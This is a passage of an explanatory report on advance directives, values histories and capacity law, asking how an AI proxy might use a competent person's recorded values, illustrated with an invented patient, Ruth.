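# Recording a person's values while competent for later use by an AI proxy

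## What is a record of values for, and what could an AI proxy do with it?

Dementia, stroke, head injury and severe illness can leave a person unable to make decisions that someone still has to make. Many people prepare for this while they are well by filling in a form, naming a relative to speak for them, or telling friends what they would and would not put up with. A record of values is anything of this kind that a person makes or approves while competent and means as guidance for the proxy, the person or system that decides later. Today the proxy is a relative, friend or guardian. This report calls them a human proxy, though medical papers often say "surrogate". An AI proxy would be an AI system that uses the record to advise on the decision or make it.

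### Capacity, directives and proxies

A proxy gains authority over a particular decision when the person lacks the capacity to make it. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs England and Wales, a person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it (a short while can be enough), use or weigh it, and communicate a choice. An unwise choice does not by itself show that the person lacks capacity.

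Someone can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. The comments to the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model statute for US states to adopt, describe a person who knows they want their adult child to make medical decisions for them but cannot understand the risks and benefits of particular treatments. That person may be able to appoint the child but not to give valid treatment instructions. Capacity can also return, as when an infection clears and the delirium it caused ends.

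People are often unable to make their own decisions when serious medical choices arise. The Institute of Medicine's *Dying in America* (2015) collected estimates that 40 percent of adult medical inpatients and 44 to 69 percent of nursing-home residents cannot make their own treatment decisions. In one large US study of people who died at 60 or older, 70 percent of those who faced treatment decisions in their final days could not take part in them.

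The usual legal tool is the advance directive, a document that states wishes about future care, names a proxy, or both. A living will is a directive that gives treatment instructions. In 1976, California made such instructions binding on the doctors of terminally ill patients, and every US state now has a law on directives. The Institute of Medicine nonetheless found living wills "disappointingly ineffective" at improving care near the end of life or matching it to people's informed preferences. It put more hope in advance care planning, the process of thinking about, discussing and recording wishes, which people can return to as their health changes. In a 2013 survey of nearly 2,100 US adults, 90 percent thought it important to talk with family about wishes for the end of life, but fewer than 30 percent had done so.

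Under the Uniform Law Commission's act, a human proxy can be an agent, a guardian or a default surrogate. The person may appoint an agent by signing a power of attorney for health care, and a court may appoint a guardian. If there is no agent or guardian to act, a default surrogate is drawn from a ranked list. The list starts with anyone the person has picked informally, continues through spouse, adult children, parents and other relatives, and ends with any adult who has shown "special care and concern" and knows the person's values.

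A proxy can decide by substituted judgment, which means choosing what the person would choose if they had capacity, or by best interests, which means choosing what is best for the person overall. The US act puts substituted judgment first. The agent must follow the person's directions and any other wishes that the agent knows or can reasonably find out, and turns to best interests only when these don't settle the decision. Even then, the agent must give most weight to what the person is communicating now, in words or otherwise.

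The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* makes best interests the general standard but includes much of substituted judgment in it. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially any relevant statement written while they had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the choice. A US agent under the uniform act has to follow the wishes in a person's letter, whereas an English decision-maker has to weigh them with everything else, unless the letter amounts to a formal advance decision to refuse treatment. In Singapore, according to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), doctors deciding on resuscitation need not follow an advance care plan or an appointed proxy.

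### Four kinds of record

Explicit rules pair a condition with an action. For example, the optional form in the Uniform Law Commission's act has a box that signers can mark to refuse life-sustaining treatment if they are not expected to recover from a condition that prevents them from communicating with people they care about, caring for themselves, and recognising family and friends.

Statements of values express a person's priorities without specifying treatments. Further down the same form, the signer rates six things as very important, somewhat important or not important. They include staying alive as long as possible with substantial mental limitations, freedom from significant pain, and independence. The drafters added this part because critics had complained that directives focus on particular treatments and give a proxy little guidance when something unforeseen happens. A values history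 serves the same purpose at greater length, using a form or interview to record what matters to the person and why.

The form also has a box where a person can give the proxy leeway to depart from the wishes recorded on the rest of the page. If the person leaves it blank, the proxy must follow the instructions even when the proxy thinks something else would be better.

Life stories and conversations are less structured records, such as letters, recorded interviews, talks with a doctor, and exchanges with a chatbot. In them, a person might explain why they nursed a parent at home or what frightened them about a hospital stay. These explanations give reasons that a tick-box would not capture, but the proxy has to work out what those reasons imply for a choice the person may never have mentioned.

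The newest kind is a model trained on the person. A preference predictor is any statistical or AI model that estimates what a particular person would choose. Some predictors rely mostly on other people's data. McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues (2020) imagined one called CareDecider in *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* In their example, a woman arrives at hospital in a coma with almost no chance of cognitive recovery. According to her profile, she is strongly religious, and 97 percent of strongly religious users in the database want life-sustaining treatment whatever the circumstances. From this and other factors, the system predicts with 94 percent confidence that she would want artificial feeding.

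A learned model of a person draws on that person's own answers, writings or behaviour. Sim and colleagues built a simple prototype, ACPAgent, on the language model GPT-4o. Fifteen people trained it by entering their preferences and working through five scenarios about resuscitation. A model like this counts as a record only if the person made or approved it as guidance. A model assembled from a patient's old emails after the patient has lost capacity is not a record, however well it predicts, because the patient never approved it.

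### Three roles for an AI proxy

An AI proxy could have one of three roles. In the most limited, it searches the person's record and shows the relevant passages to a human, who reads them and decides. In the second, it recommends the option that the record seems to support, and a human accepts or rejects the advice. In the third, it makes the decision itself, and doctors or carers act on it as they would on the decision of an appointed agent.

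McElfresh and colleagues compare two imagined systems that have different roles but whose underlying software "may be identical". Patients would name the first, CareDecider, as their proxy. The second, PrefList, would use its model only to choose which questions to ask the patient, and the clinician would later see only the patient's own answers. PrefList's more modest role also has risks. If its training data came mainly from older white men, it might ask everyone else uninformative questions, and this would be harder to spot than a bad recommendation. A system that picks passages from a long record could similarly mislead by what it leaves out.

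Participants in Sim and colleagues' study imagined ACPAgent in several roles along this range: an aid for working out one's own wishes, an educational tool, an advocate that defends the person's wishes when relatives disagree, and a proxy whose choices need a human signature. The researchers thought the advocate role was the most promising. Where the proxy falls on the range depends on the person signing. If that person can refuse, and sometimes does, the system is recommending. McElfresh and colleagues wondered whether a doctor who came to trust such a system would eventually stop questioning it, in which case the system would effectively be making the decisions.

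### What the law lets an AI do

Under the Uniform Law Commission's act, a health care agent must be a human being, which rules out companies and software. The act defines an agent as "an individual" whom the patient has appointed, and an individual as "an adult or emancipated minor". Its wider term, "person", includes companies, non-profit bodies and government agencies, but the act does not use that term for agents. Default surrogates must also be individuals. A guardian need only be a "person", which might allow an organisation to serve if the state's guardianship law permits it, but an AI system would not qualify because it is not a legal entity.

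A model act has no force until a state enacts it. Delaware did so in September 2024, as the Cape Gazette's *Five Things to Know About the New Law* (2025) reported, and the Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025) brought the same definitions of agent and individual into force on 1 January 2026. Nebraska's *Health Care Surrogacy Act*, in CounselStack's text, has the same effect in different words, defining an agent as "a natural person". In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires an attorney for personal welfare to be an individual aged 18 or over, but allows a trust corporation to serve as attorney for property and affairs alone. Such a company could presumably use AI to manage someone's accounts, but the company would hold the authority and be responsible for the results.

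That rules out an AI proxy making decisions, but it could still find evidence and make recommendations, and the US act is quite favorable to both. A health-care instruction can be spoken and needs no signature, witness or set form, and a court may not refuse it effect merely because it is electronic. What a person tells a chatbot could therefore qualify if it states goals or wishes about care. An agent also has to follow wishes that are "reasonably ascertainable", and an agent who holds a searchable archive of the patient's own words would struggle to argue that the wishes in it could not be found.

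A learned model is harder to fit under the act because its prediction is not a direction that the patient gave. The patient could still leave instructions to use the model, since the act lets people state how they want others to make decisions about their care. It is doubtful that the patient could also require the agent to adopt whatever the model produces. The agent owes a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty, and copying an output seems a poor way to fulfill it.

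CareDecider's imagined users print and sign a power of attorney that names the software as their agent. That appointment would fail in Utah or Delaware, but the answers they typed in could still serve as instructions to a human proxy. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, considers chatbots with authority to make medical decisions after a person loses capacity, and calls for legal clarity about their status. The statutes above are already clear on appointment, but they give much less guidance on how far a human agent may rely on a machine.

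### People with no one to appoint

A rule that the proxy must be human works only if a suitable human exists. Researchers call isolated older people living in the community "elder orphans" if they have no available relative, proxy or carer. *Terminology for "Elder Orphans" and Aging Well* cites the only estimate its authors knew of, from an analysis of 6,680 older Americans, which estimated that about 3 percent were in this position and another 21 percent were at risk of it. *Current situation of the hospitalization of persons without family in Japan* cites US figures for people who are already very ill. Patients with no one to decide for them accounted for 5.5 percent of deaths in intensive care and 3 percent of nursing-home residents. *Going it Alone*, a review of the research, found very little of it. The research it did find described people who were more often single and childless, had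 less money, and often had dementia.

Six of the 15 people whom Sim and colleagues recruited could not name anyone they would trust as proxy. That sample is far too small to show how common the problem is, but it suggests that people with no one to name might want an AI proxy. Longer lives and smaller families should increase their number. People who can name a relative may still be misrepresented, since human proxies misstate the patient's wishes in about a third of cases.

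AI systems that act for people are already on sale. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can carry out tasks on a user's computer without waiting for a request (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They became available in December 2026 on a $20-a-month subscription (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Both Dots and Meta's rival product, Muse, can access a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

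An AI agent that pays a person's bills and answers their letters could end up acting as a sort of proxy without being appointed under a health care statute. A user who develops dementia does not lose the subscription, so the agent could continue this work long after the user can no longer check it. It would also have years of correspondence to draw on, most of which the user never meant as guidance.

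### Ruth

Ruth is an invented 70-year-old, a retired music teacher with early Alzheimer's disease and no close family. She lives in her own home, which has a garden. She can still understand and weigh decisions about her future, so she has time to leave a record. The proxy who eventually reads it may never have met her.

Eight years later, her proxy must make two decisions that she no longer can. She has pneumonia, and the proxy must decide whether to send her to hospital for ventilation, in which a machine supports or takes over her breathing. The proxy must also decide whether to move her from her home and garden to a safer residence. People disagree about whether the wishes she recorded at 70 should bind her at 78, when she seems content. Philosophers use the term "precedent autonomy" for the claim that they should.

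In England, Ruth's lack of family would trigger a safeguard. Where there is nobody suitable to consult except paid carers, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires the health service to instruct an independent advocate before it provides serious medical treatment. The health service or local authority must also do so before it arranges a care-home stay of eight weeks or more. Regulations may require the advocate to find out what the person's wishes, beliefs and values would be, which is close to the evidence-finding role for an AI. Urgent treatment, which pneumonia may need, can go ahead without the advocate.

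The Uniform Law Commission's act limits the agent's power to approve the move if the residence is a nursing home. If Ruth objects to going, could reasonably live elsewhere and is not terminally ill, her agent may not consent to a stay of more than 100 days (states can set a different number) unless she authorised it in a directive. The form has a box for that permission, so at 70 she could decide whether her later objection should be able to stop the move.

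Directives were designed for choices like ventilation, and most of the evidence about records and proxies comes from medical decisions near the end of life. Much less of it concerns where a person lives or how they spend their days, so applying it to Ruth's home and garden relies partly on analogy.

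## Can a person's wishes be written as rules for a proxy to apply?

Suppose that at 70 Ruth writes, "If I have no reasonable hope of recovery, do not put me on a ventilator." This is a rule that if condition C holds, the proxy should refuse treatment T (under other rules, it might accept T, or try it and see). To apply the rule, a proxy only has to establish whether C is true and whether the proposed treatment is T. Software seems ideal for this, and a human proxy would not have to guess at Ruth's values.

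### The Medical Directive

The physicians Linda and Ezekiel Emanuel published the best-known form of this type, the Medical Directive, in 1989. It is a grid with four scenarios: a coma with some chance of recovery, a persistent vegetative state (awake but unaware), dementia, and dementia with a terminal illness. For each scenario, the form lists pain relief and eleven other treatments and tests, from cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), ventilation and major surgery to antibiotics and simple diagnostic tests. A person completing the form therefore has 48 cells to fill in.

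In *Advance directives for medical care* (Emanuel, Barry and colleagues, 1991), outpatients took a median of 14 minutes to give the form's 48 answers, or less than 18 seconds each. They refused life-sustaining treatment in 71 percent of their answers. The figure was 57 percent for a coma with a chance of recovery, 79 percent for dementia, 85 percent for a vegetative state and 87 percent for dementia with a terminal illness. Answers varied little between treatments, even very different ones. People seem to have judged mainly the state they would be living in, so many of the 48 answers may add little to what one answer per state would have shown.

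The grid also leaves out factors that could change Ruth's answer. She might accept a ventilator if she had a good chance of leaving hospital, or for three days but not three months, or only for an illness that could clear up. Each new factor multiplies the number of cells. With three grades of prognosis, three lengths of treatment and a yes or no for reversibility, the grid would have 48 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 864 cells. Some combinations make no sense, and the coma scenario already includes a prognosis, so a real form could be shorter. But at the outpatients' pace, 864 cells would take more than four hours to fill in, and the form would still not distinguish pneumonia from a stroke or a broken hip. Covering five such emergencies separately would bring the total to 4,320 cells.

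### How Ruth's rule could go wrong

At 78, Ruth has Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia, and her proxy consults the rule, which applies when there is "no reasonable hope of recovery". She will not recover from Alzheimer's but may well recover from pneumonia. The rule doesn't specify which illness she had in mind or what chance of recovery counts as reasonable.

Making the wording more medical doesn't necessarily help. Many directives apply only when a condition is "irreversible" or "terminal", and Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning*, point out that doctors and proxies often struggle to tell when a patient has reached that state. According to research quoted by Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) in *Enough*, an attack on living wills, the median prognosis for heart failure patients on the day before death is still a 50 percent chance of living another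 six months. The American Medical Association's guidance, *Advance directives* (2022), makes the doctor responsible for determining whether the patient's circumstances meet the directive's thresholds, so when a threshold is vague, the doctor makes much of the decision.

Even a more precise rule might cover a case Ruth did not mean. Suppose she had written, "If I have dementia and no longer recognise my friends, no ventilator." Her proxy could check that condition in an afternoon. But she may have been picturing months on a machine, while the doctors are proposing a few days until the antibiotics work. Sudore and Fried describe a patient with lung cancer who has refused ventilation and then has an episode of heart failure that a short time on a ventilator could treat successfully. They think the proxy and doctors may need to re-evaluate the refusal.

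The rule might also miss a case she meant it to cover. The hospital may offer a tight-fitting mask instead of a tube, and it is unclear from the rule whether a mask counts as a ventilator. A decision may also come earlier, when a carer asks whether to send her to hospital for intravenous antibiotics. Sudore and Fried note that directives may cover only high-technology treatments, while proxies often face decisions about repeated hospital stays and antibiotics for someone with dementia.

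*Respecting End-of-Life Treatment Preferences* (Crane, Wittink and Doukas, 2005) describes a real case of this kind. A woman with advanced cancer had told her doctor she did not want CPR if her heart stopped. In hospital she developed a life-threatening blood clot in the lung, which her directive did not mention, and she was too ill to explain her wishes. Because her heart was still beating, the hospital doctor felt obliged to start ventilation and drugs to support her blood pressure. Her records had little about her values that might have shown what she would want.

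Fixing one of these faults tends to make another worse. If Ruth refuses only long-term ventilation, she can still have the few days on a ventilator that she would have accepted, but her proxy must now predict how long she will need it. If she widens her refusal to "any help with breathing", she also refuses an oxygen tube under her nose. *Hope for the Future*, a critique of traditional directives, argues that existing forms use some phrases that are too vague, such as "If I am close to death", and others that are too specific to help in common situations, such as "persistent vegetative state".

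### When precision is worth the trouble

Lawmakers have the same problem. They can require restaurants to keep meat below a stated temperature, which is a rule, or to store it safely, which is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of this choice, Kaplow (1992) defines the difference by timing: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a judge or official decides afterwards what a standard required. Rules usually cost more to create but less to interpret and apply.

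Drafting a precise rule takes time once, whereas interpreting a person's wishes takes time in every case, so a rule is worth drafting when the same question keeps returning. Suppose Ruth needs five hours to work out a good rule about ventilation, and it saves her proxy two hours of deliberation each time. She would have to be a candidate for ventilation three times before the rule saved time overall. Most situations she could write rules for will happen once or never. Avoiding wrong decisions matters far more than saving hours, but it is also a reason against precise rules, because a rule written eight years early cannot reflect anything the proxy learns at the bedside.

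Precise rules are more worth writing for some decisions than others. Chest infections often recur in late dementia, so a proxy might repeatedly use a rule about going to hospital for them. Rules also help in emergencies, when there is little time to interpret a person's wishes. And Ruth has no family, so she might prefer a blunt rule to a stranger's discretion, even knowing it will sometimes be wrong.

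A printed form is drafted once for everyone who signs it, which is one reason to use the Emanuels' grid instead of starting from a blank page. Signers still have to think through their own choices, though, and 18 seconds a cell leaves little time for that. An AI system could help by raising awkward cases with Ruth before she signs, such as the mask or the three-day illness. But if an AI proxy could read a long record and apply a general standard reliably in seconds, Ruth would have less reason to settle everything in advance.

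All of this comes from law and medicine, but it probably also applies to decisions about Ruth's home. Any carer can check a rule such as "Keep me at home unless I have gone out alone at night twice in a month", but under it Ruth would lose her home after two harmless trips to the garden.

### Five things that have to go right

Fagerlin and Schneider set out five conditions that must all hold for a policy of living wills to work. People must have living wills, decide what they would want, and state it accurately. The document must then reach whoever is making the decision, and that person must understand and follow it. If each condition held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

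When Fagerlin and Schneider wrote, roughly 18 percent of Americans had living wills. In one study of dialysis patients, all thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35 percent had one. Many people prefer to leave the decision to their family, and Fagerlin and Schneider doubt that more education would change this. This is a good argument against spending public money to get everyone to sign a living will, but it is irrelevant to whether one would work for Ruth, who is willing to write one.

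The next condition, deciding what one would want, is harder to dismiss. Only 46 percent of people in Oregon knew that patients may legally stop life-sustaining treatment, although the state had recently held two referendums on assisted suicide. Answers also depend on wording. When 201 older people considered an intervention, they chose it 12 percent of the time if the description was negative, 18 percent if it used the wording of an existing directive, and 30 percent if it was positive. At least once, 77 percent changed their minds even though the medical case stayed the same. It is hard to say which of those answers a proxy should enforce, and illness or the passing of time can also change what people want.

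When Schneider asked people what their living wills said, the most common answer, in full, was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable." Early forms were vague, so drafters wrote elaborate questionnaires, which contained more than people could understand. Fagerlin and Schneider conclude that no form can state people's wishes accurately, though their evidence shows only that the existing forms did it badly.

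Living wills also often failed to reach the people treating the patient. In one study, 62 percent of patients had not given theirs to their doctor. Researchers who checked the hospital charts of 182 patients with living wills found the form itself in 16 percent of the charts. In another study, only 35 percent of nursing-home residents had their living will with them when they transferred to hospital. Fagerlin and Schneider call this the most fixable of the five problems but think the effort and expense would be unsustainable. Of their judgements, this one has held up least well, because making a document available to any hospital is now mostly a software problem.

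Even when a living will was available, people did not reliably follow it. In 30 of 39 cases where an incapacitated patient's living will was in the medical record, someone other than the person the patient had appointed made the decisions. In another study, a quarter of patients received care inconsistent with their living wills. In a randomised trial, proxies who could consult a living will predicted the patient's choices no better than proxies who could not.

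Doctors also used their own judgement about which treatments to withhold. In a study that gave them a treatment-specific directive, a named proxy and an earlier discussion with the patient, all were willing to withhold CPR, but only 80 percent would withhold antibiotics and only 13 percent would withhold pain medication. An AI proxy that applied every line literally would be more consistent than these doctors, but many patients would presumably be glad that most of the doctors would not withhold pain relief.

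Fagerlin and Schneider would abandon living wills as public policy but keep powers of attorney, because an appointed proxy knows more at the time of the decision than the patient could have known in advance. This seems sensible for most people, but Ruth has nobody to appoint.

### Did directives apply to the decisions that arose?

SUPPORT, a US study of more than 9,000 seriously ill hospital patients, found that advance directives had little effect on decisions. In *Do advance directives provide instructions that direct care?*, Teno, Licks and colleagues (1997) read the directives in the patients' records to see whether their content was part of the reason.

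According to Fagerlin and Schneider's summary, Teno's team saw no evidence that a doctor had simply decided to ignore a directive. The instructions were often too vague to apply to the patient's situation, and relatives were often absent or too overwhelmed to argue for them. Doctors and families also did not treat a directive as relevant until the patient seemed "absolutely, hopelessly ill", and by then treatment looked pointless to everyone. A directive applied only at that stage changes nothing, even if everyone follows it. To make a difference, Ruth's rule would have to apply while a reasonable doctor might still want to treat her, which is also when a mistake would harm her most.

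Directives have worked somewhat better outside big teaching hospitals. Crane and colleagues cite a community study in which living wills and long relationships with patients influenced the treatment decisions of primary care doctors, who used few life-sustaining treatments for the dying. In another study, more people had directives and adherence to them rose after a large local programme. That study was retrospective, so other changes in local care may explain some of the improvement. Still, both suggest directives work better where the people applying them already know the patient or have worked on planning together. An AI proxy reading Ruth's record for the first time would have neither advantage.

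### Where rules work well

Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds, and their refusal avoids most of the problems with Ruth's rule. It applies whatever the diagnosis or prognosis, so the proxy has no vague condition to interpret. In Kaplow's terms, it is a rule with very little detail, which makes it easy to write and apply. The signer still has to say whether it covers clotting factors made from donated blood, or the patient's own blood returned during surgery, but these questions have definite answers.

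Even critics of directives allow for cases like this. Fagerlin and Schneider can imagine recommending a living will to someone whose preferences are "specific, strong, and delineable", especially if the medical situation is plain and the crisis is close. Sudore and Fried accept instructions from people whose consistent preferences rest on long-held beliefs. Ruth might have one or two refusals that firm, and she could write those down without filling in the other 862 cells.

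A rule is also easy to audit. If a proxy refuses blood for a Jehovah's Witness, a relative or judge can compare the signed sentence with the treatment offered and see whether the proxy applied the rule correctly. That would be especially useful with an AI proxy, whose reading of someone's general values might be hard to check. However, an audit can't show whether Ruth would have wanted the rule followed.

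Specific instructions can also carry legal weight that general wishes lack, as formal refusals of treatment do in England. *Hope for the Future* notes that American statutes protect doctors who honour directives. In 2005, Crane and colleagues listed five states, including California and New York, that required "clear and convincing" evidence about a specific condition or treatment. In such a state, a patient who left only general remarks may keep receiving treatment they would have refused.

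### Rules that a computer can read

Hospitals can now exchange directives as structured data. HL7, an organisation that writes technical standards for health records, maintains FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format that lets different computer systems share those records. HL7's *PACIO Advance Directive Interoperability Implementation Guide*, first published in January 2024, explains how to put directives into that format. As of November 2026, the working draft of the second version also covers orders written by clinicians, such as do-not-resuscitate orders, and leaves psychiatric directives to later versions.

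HL7's format has a place for each part of a rule: a code for the type of treatment, an optional field for the condition, and a field for the answer, which can be a choice from a list or a sentence in the person's own words. The treatments can include ventilation and antibiotics, and HL7's draft also has an element called "Trial Period", apparently for treatments that a person would accept for a limited time. A hospital computer could therefore find Ruth's instruction about ventilators within seconds, which deals with much of the problem of missing documents.

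The condition under which a wish applies can be harder to code than the treatment. In HL7's sample record for an invented patient, Betsy Smith-Johnson, CPR has a code, but her answer is a sentence asking her healthcare agent to decide. The condition field contains only a remark that medical staff may not be able to follow her wishes. In another HL7 example, the invented patient Roger McBee also leaves CPR to his agent, but "absolutely" refuses it if his chances of leaving hospital are "slim to none". His HL7 care plan has codes for a persistent vegetative state and an irreversible coma, but lists "little or no chance of recovery" without a code.

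Ruth's rule would fit easily into this format, with a code for ventilation, the answer "no", and "no reasonable hope of recovery" typed into the condition field, but the condition would be as vague as it was on paper. A language model could read the phrase, but to act on it, the model would have to decide what chance of recovery is reasonable. One system might set the threshold at 1 percent and another at 10, neither of which Ruth chose, and the two could treat her differently from identical records.

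Ruth could supply a number herself, but her proxy would then depend on a doctor's estimate of her chances. She could also record what she fears. HL7's format can record personal goals as well as instructions, and one of its examples is "Avoiding prolonged dependence on machines". If she feared prolonged dependence, her proxy would have some reason to think she could accept a few days on a ventilator.

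## What does a values history record, and does it settle a decision?

A values history records the reasons for a person's wishes, such as Ruth's fear of long dependence on machines, before a proxy needs to know them. Two forms with that name appeared in the United States in the late 1980s, and they record rather different things.

### A form for patients nobody knew

In 1987, a programme in New Mexico began training volunteers as temporary guardians for hospital patients who had no family or anyone else to decide for them. *Reflecting on Values* (Gibson, 1990) describes how hospital ethics committees in Albuquerque and Santa Fe kept encountering such patients, most of whom came from long-term care or had been homeless. The volunteers had to choose as the patient would have chosen wherever possible. Because these patients were unlikely to have left clear medical instructions, the volunteers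 drew up a list of mostly non-medical questions about what concerned the patient most.

The people running the programme soon saw that it would be better for everyone to answer the questions themselves while they still could. A follow-on project tried the form in retirement communities, hospices and churches, and produced a version for high-school students to fill in and then discuss with their parents and grandparents.

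The first part of the form lists legal documents the person has signed and wishes they have expressed about procedures such as dialysis and CPR, including whom they told and when. The second part has open questions on ten subjects, including independence, relationships, religion, money and the person's home. Some concern illness, such as how the person feels about life-sustaining measures if they had Alzheimer's disease, but many are about other parts of life, such as "What makes you laugh/cry?" and "What do you fear most?" One question is whether the person would rather spend less on care so that relatives inherit more, and another is how hard it is to keep up the kind of home they find comfortable. A grid of treatments has no place for these answers, but Ruth's proxy will need them when deciding where she should live.

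Gibson defends the form by arguing that living wills record "medical conclusions", while a values history records the "value premises" people use, consciously or not, to reach them. In Ruth's ventilator decision, one premise is that she dreads spending months on a machine, and another is the medical prediction that this pneumonia will probably clear up within a week. The conclusion is that she should have the ventilator. A living will contains only a conclusion, which Ruth would have had to reach eight years early by guessing the medical premise. If she records a values history instead, it contains the premise about her, and the proxy gets the medical one from the doctors when the decision has to be made.

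Gibson also considers facts about who a person is now to be the only information in this area that is "real and not hypothetical". That is true of what makes Ruth laugh, but the form also covers how failing abilities would change her attitude to independence, and at age 70 she can only guess at that.

The argument also needs a premise about how much dependence on machines Ruth would accept to stay alive. She dreads long dependence and enjoys being alive, but the form doesn't require her to weigh one against the other. Her proxy has to judge that, and two proxies reading the same form could judge it differently. Gibson presents the form as a supplement to a living will or power of attorney, not as a replacement.

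### A form that goes on to instructions

In 1987, the family doctor David Doukas and the ethicist Laurence McCullough developed a different type of form with the same name as the New Mexico form. Lambert, Gibson and Nathanson (1990) mention it in a note to *The Values History*, their article about the New Mexico form. Doukas and McCullough's form starts with values and ends with instructions. Doukas and McCullough (1991) present an updated version in an article also called *The Values History*.

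The opening question is whether length of life or quality of life matters more. The person then picks the values important to them from a list that includes dignity and comfort, and can add their own. The directives come next and cover CPR, breathing machines, feeding tubes, dialysis, admission to intensive care and whether a nursing home should call 911. The person can also name a relative who must have no part in the decisions. They initial and date each directive and explain it in terms of the values they chose earlier. Doukas and McCullough expect a doctor and patient to finish all this within five visits or a year.

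They want the reasons partly as a check. If a patient puts comfort first and then asks for every treatment listed, the doctor can point out the conflict while the patient is still able to resolve it. The reasons would also help a proxy years later, because they show which situations an instruction was meant to cover. Suppose Ruth had written, "No ventilator, because I don't want to spend my last months on one." Her proxy could then see that she was not refusing a few days on a ventilator to treat pneumonia.

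Seven of the directives allow a trial of the treatment as a third option besides yes and no. In a time-limited trial, doctors start the treatment and stop it on a date chosen in advance if it hasn't helped. In the other kind, they continue for as long as they judge that the patient is benefiting. Doukas and McCullough included trials because doctors often can't tell beforehand whether ventilation or antibiotics will help a particular patient. A trial lets doctors see how Ruth does on a ventilator, so nobody has to predict it.

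A fixed date protects Ruth from the long dependence she fears, but it could also end her treatment just before she would have started to recover. A limit based on benefit avoids that risk but returns much of the decision to the doctor, and "benefit" is about as vague as "reasonable hope of recovery".

### From open questions to tick-boxes

Open answers take a long time to write and interpret, so many later tools use ratings. People using UW Medicine's one-page worksheet, *Medical Values and Choices* (2022), rate items such as thinking clearly, recognising family and being free of pain most of the time as not important, somewhat important or very important. Someone could sincerely rate them all as very important. The proxy needs guidance when two items conflict, but identical ratings wouldn't show which one matters more to the person.

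One remedy is to force a choice. *Patient values informing medical treatment* (Milnes, Corke and colleagues, 2017) reports an Australian survey in which people rated dignity, avoiding pain and suffering, living as long as possible, and independence, then had to pick one as the main priority for their doctor. Another remedy is to put the trade-off into the item. On UW Medicine's worksheet, people rate how important it is to be free of pain even if they must give up conversation with family and friends. Such items are much more useful to a proxy, but a complete set would need one for every pair of values that might clash, which means up to six items for four values and 45 for ten.

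A worksheet available from VetsFirst covers conditions instead of values. For each condition, such as living in a nursing home, being confused all the time or no longer recognising friends, people tick whether life like this would be difficult but acceptable, just barely worth living, or not worth living. They can also tick that they can't answer now. The instructions are to consider each condition by itself, but people with dementia seldom have only one. If Ruth ticked "just barely worth living" for both confusion and living in a nursing home, her proxy would still have to guess what she thought of the two together.

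The New Mexico questions are also still in use. Compassion & Choices' *Values Worksheet* repeats several of them almost word for word. Virginia gives guardians a *Values History Tool* for interviewing the people in their care, which is close to what the volunteers did in 1987. The tool includes a question about anyone the person does not want involved in decisions.

### Forms made for dementia

Some newer forms are specific to dementia and tend to cover more of daily life. The University of Utah's *LEAD Guide* (2023) has questions about where people would want to live, who should care for them, and whether they think their values may change as dementia worsens. The Northwest Justice Project's *Advance Directive for Living with Dementia* (2025), written for Washington State, lets people rank the helpers they would want at home and attach a statement of their personal history and values.

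Compassion & Choices' *Dementia Values and Priorities Tool* is a 14-step online questionnaire. It describes changes common in advanced dementia, and for each one the person chooses one of three levels of care. "Live as Long as Possible" can include hospital, CPR and a breathing tube. "Treat me but not Aggressively" includes treatment for illnesses such as pneumonia but rules out life-sustaining treatment. "Allow a Natural Death" means comfort care only, which may include refusing treatment for infections.

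Despite the tool's name, these answers are mostly conclusions in Gibson's sense. They assign a level of treatment to a state of health, as the Emanuels' grid did, but with far fewer cells. If Ruth chose the middle level, her proxy would know to accept antibiotics and refuse a ventilator. But her answer would not include her reason, and none of the three levels covers a short trial on a ventilator, which she might have accepted.

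The publisher is a US non-profit that campaigns for people's wishes at the end of life and for legal medical aid in dying, in which a doctor prescribes drugs that a terminally ill patient can take to end their life. Next Avenue reported when the tool was new that laws allowing this require patients to be of sound mind, so people with dementia cannot use them. The organisation's *Let's Talk About Dementia* presents the tool as a way out of a medical system whose "default mode" is life-extending treatment.

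The tool lets people ask for everything, so these views don't invalidate anyone's answers. Still, its description of the fullest care includes the word "aggressive" and its name for the least includes "natural". In other research, small differences in wording have changed older people's choices considerably. Ruth would be wise to compare the tool with another form before signing. The University of Washington's *Dementia directive*, for example, has an option to stay out of hospital but accept treatments such as antibiotics where she lives. Another option is to refuse CPR and breathing machines, and the form explains that a person who survived such a sudden decline would probably have worse dementia afterwards. A proxy could ask a doctor whether that was likely after this pneumonia.

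### What patients made of the two approaches

A small randomised trial in Pittsburgh, published in 2002, compared a form of each kind. The researchers approached 275 outpatients aged 55 or over at two clinics; 143 refused, 69 already had a directive and 63 enrolled. Those who enrolled completed either the Emanuels' Medical Directive or a values history by the physician Robert Pearlman, and 25 people from each group later answered questions by telephone.

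Both groups liked their forms. Similar proportions talked to someone about the form afterwards (60 percent of the Medical Directive group and 56 percent of the values history group), but only one patient in each group raised the subject with a doctor. Everyone who filled in a values history named a proxy, compared with 79 percent of those who filled in the Medical Directive.

The groups differed most in how much control they thought the forms would give them. Of the people who completed the treatment grid, 84 percent (21 of 25) mostly or totally agreed that it would give them control over their care at the end of life, compared with 48 percent (12 of 25) of the values history group. But 20 percent of the grid group (five people) worried that their answers would be hard to change later, compared with 4 percent (one person) of the values history group. The groups were small, and the trial measured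 only what people thought of the forms, before anyone had to make a decision from one. Still, the patients' doubts about control were reasonable if knowing someone's values doesn't tell you which treatments they would choose.

### Does a value predict a choice?

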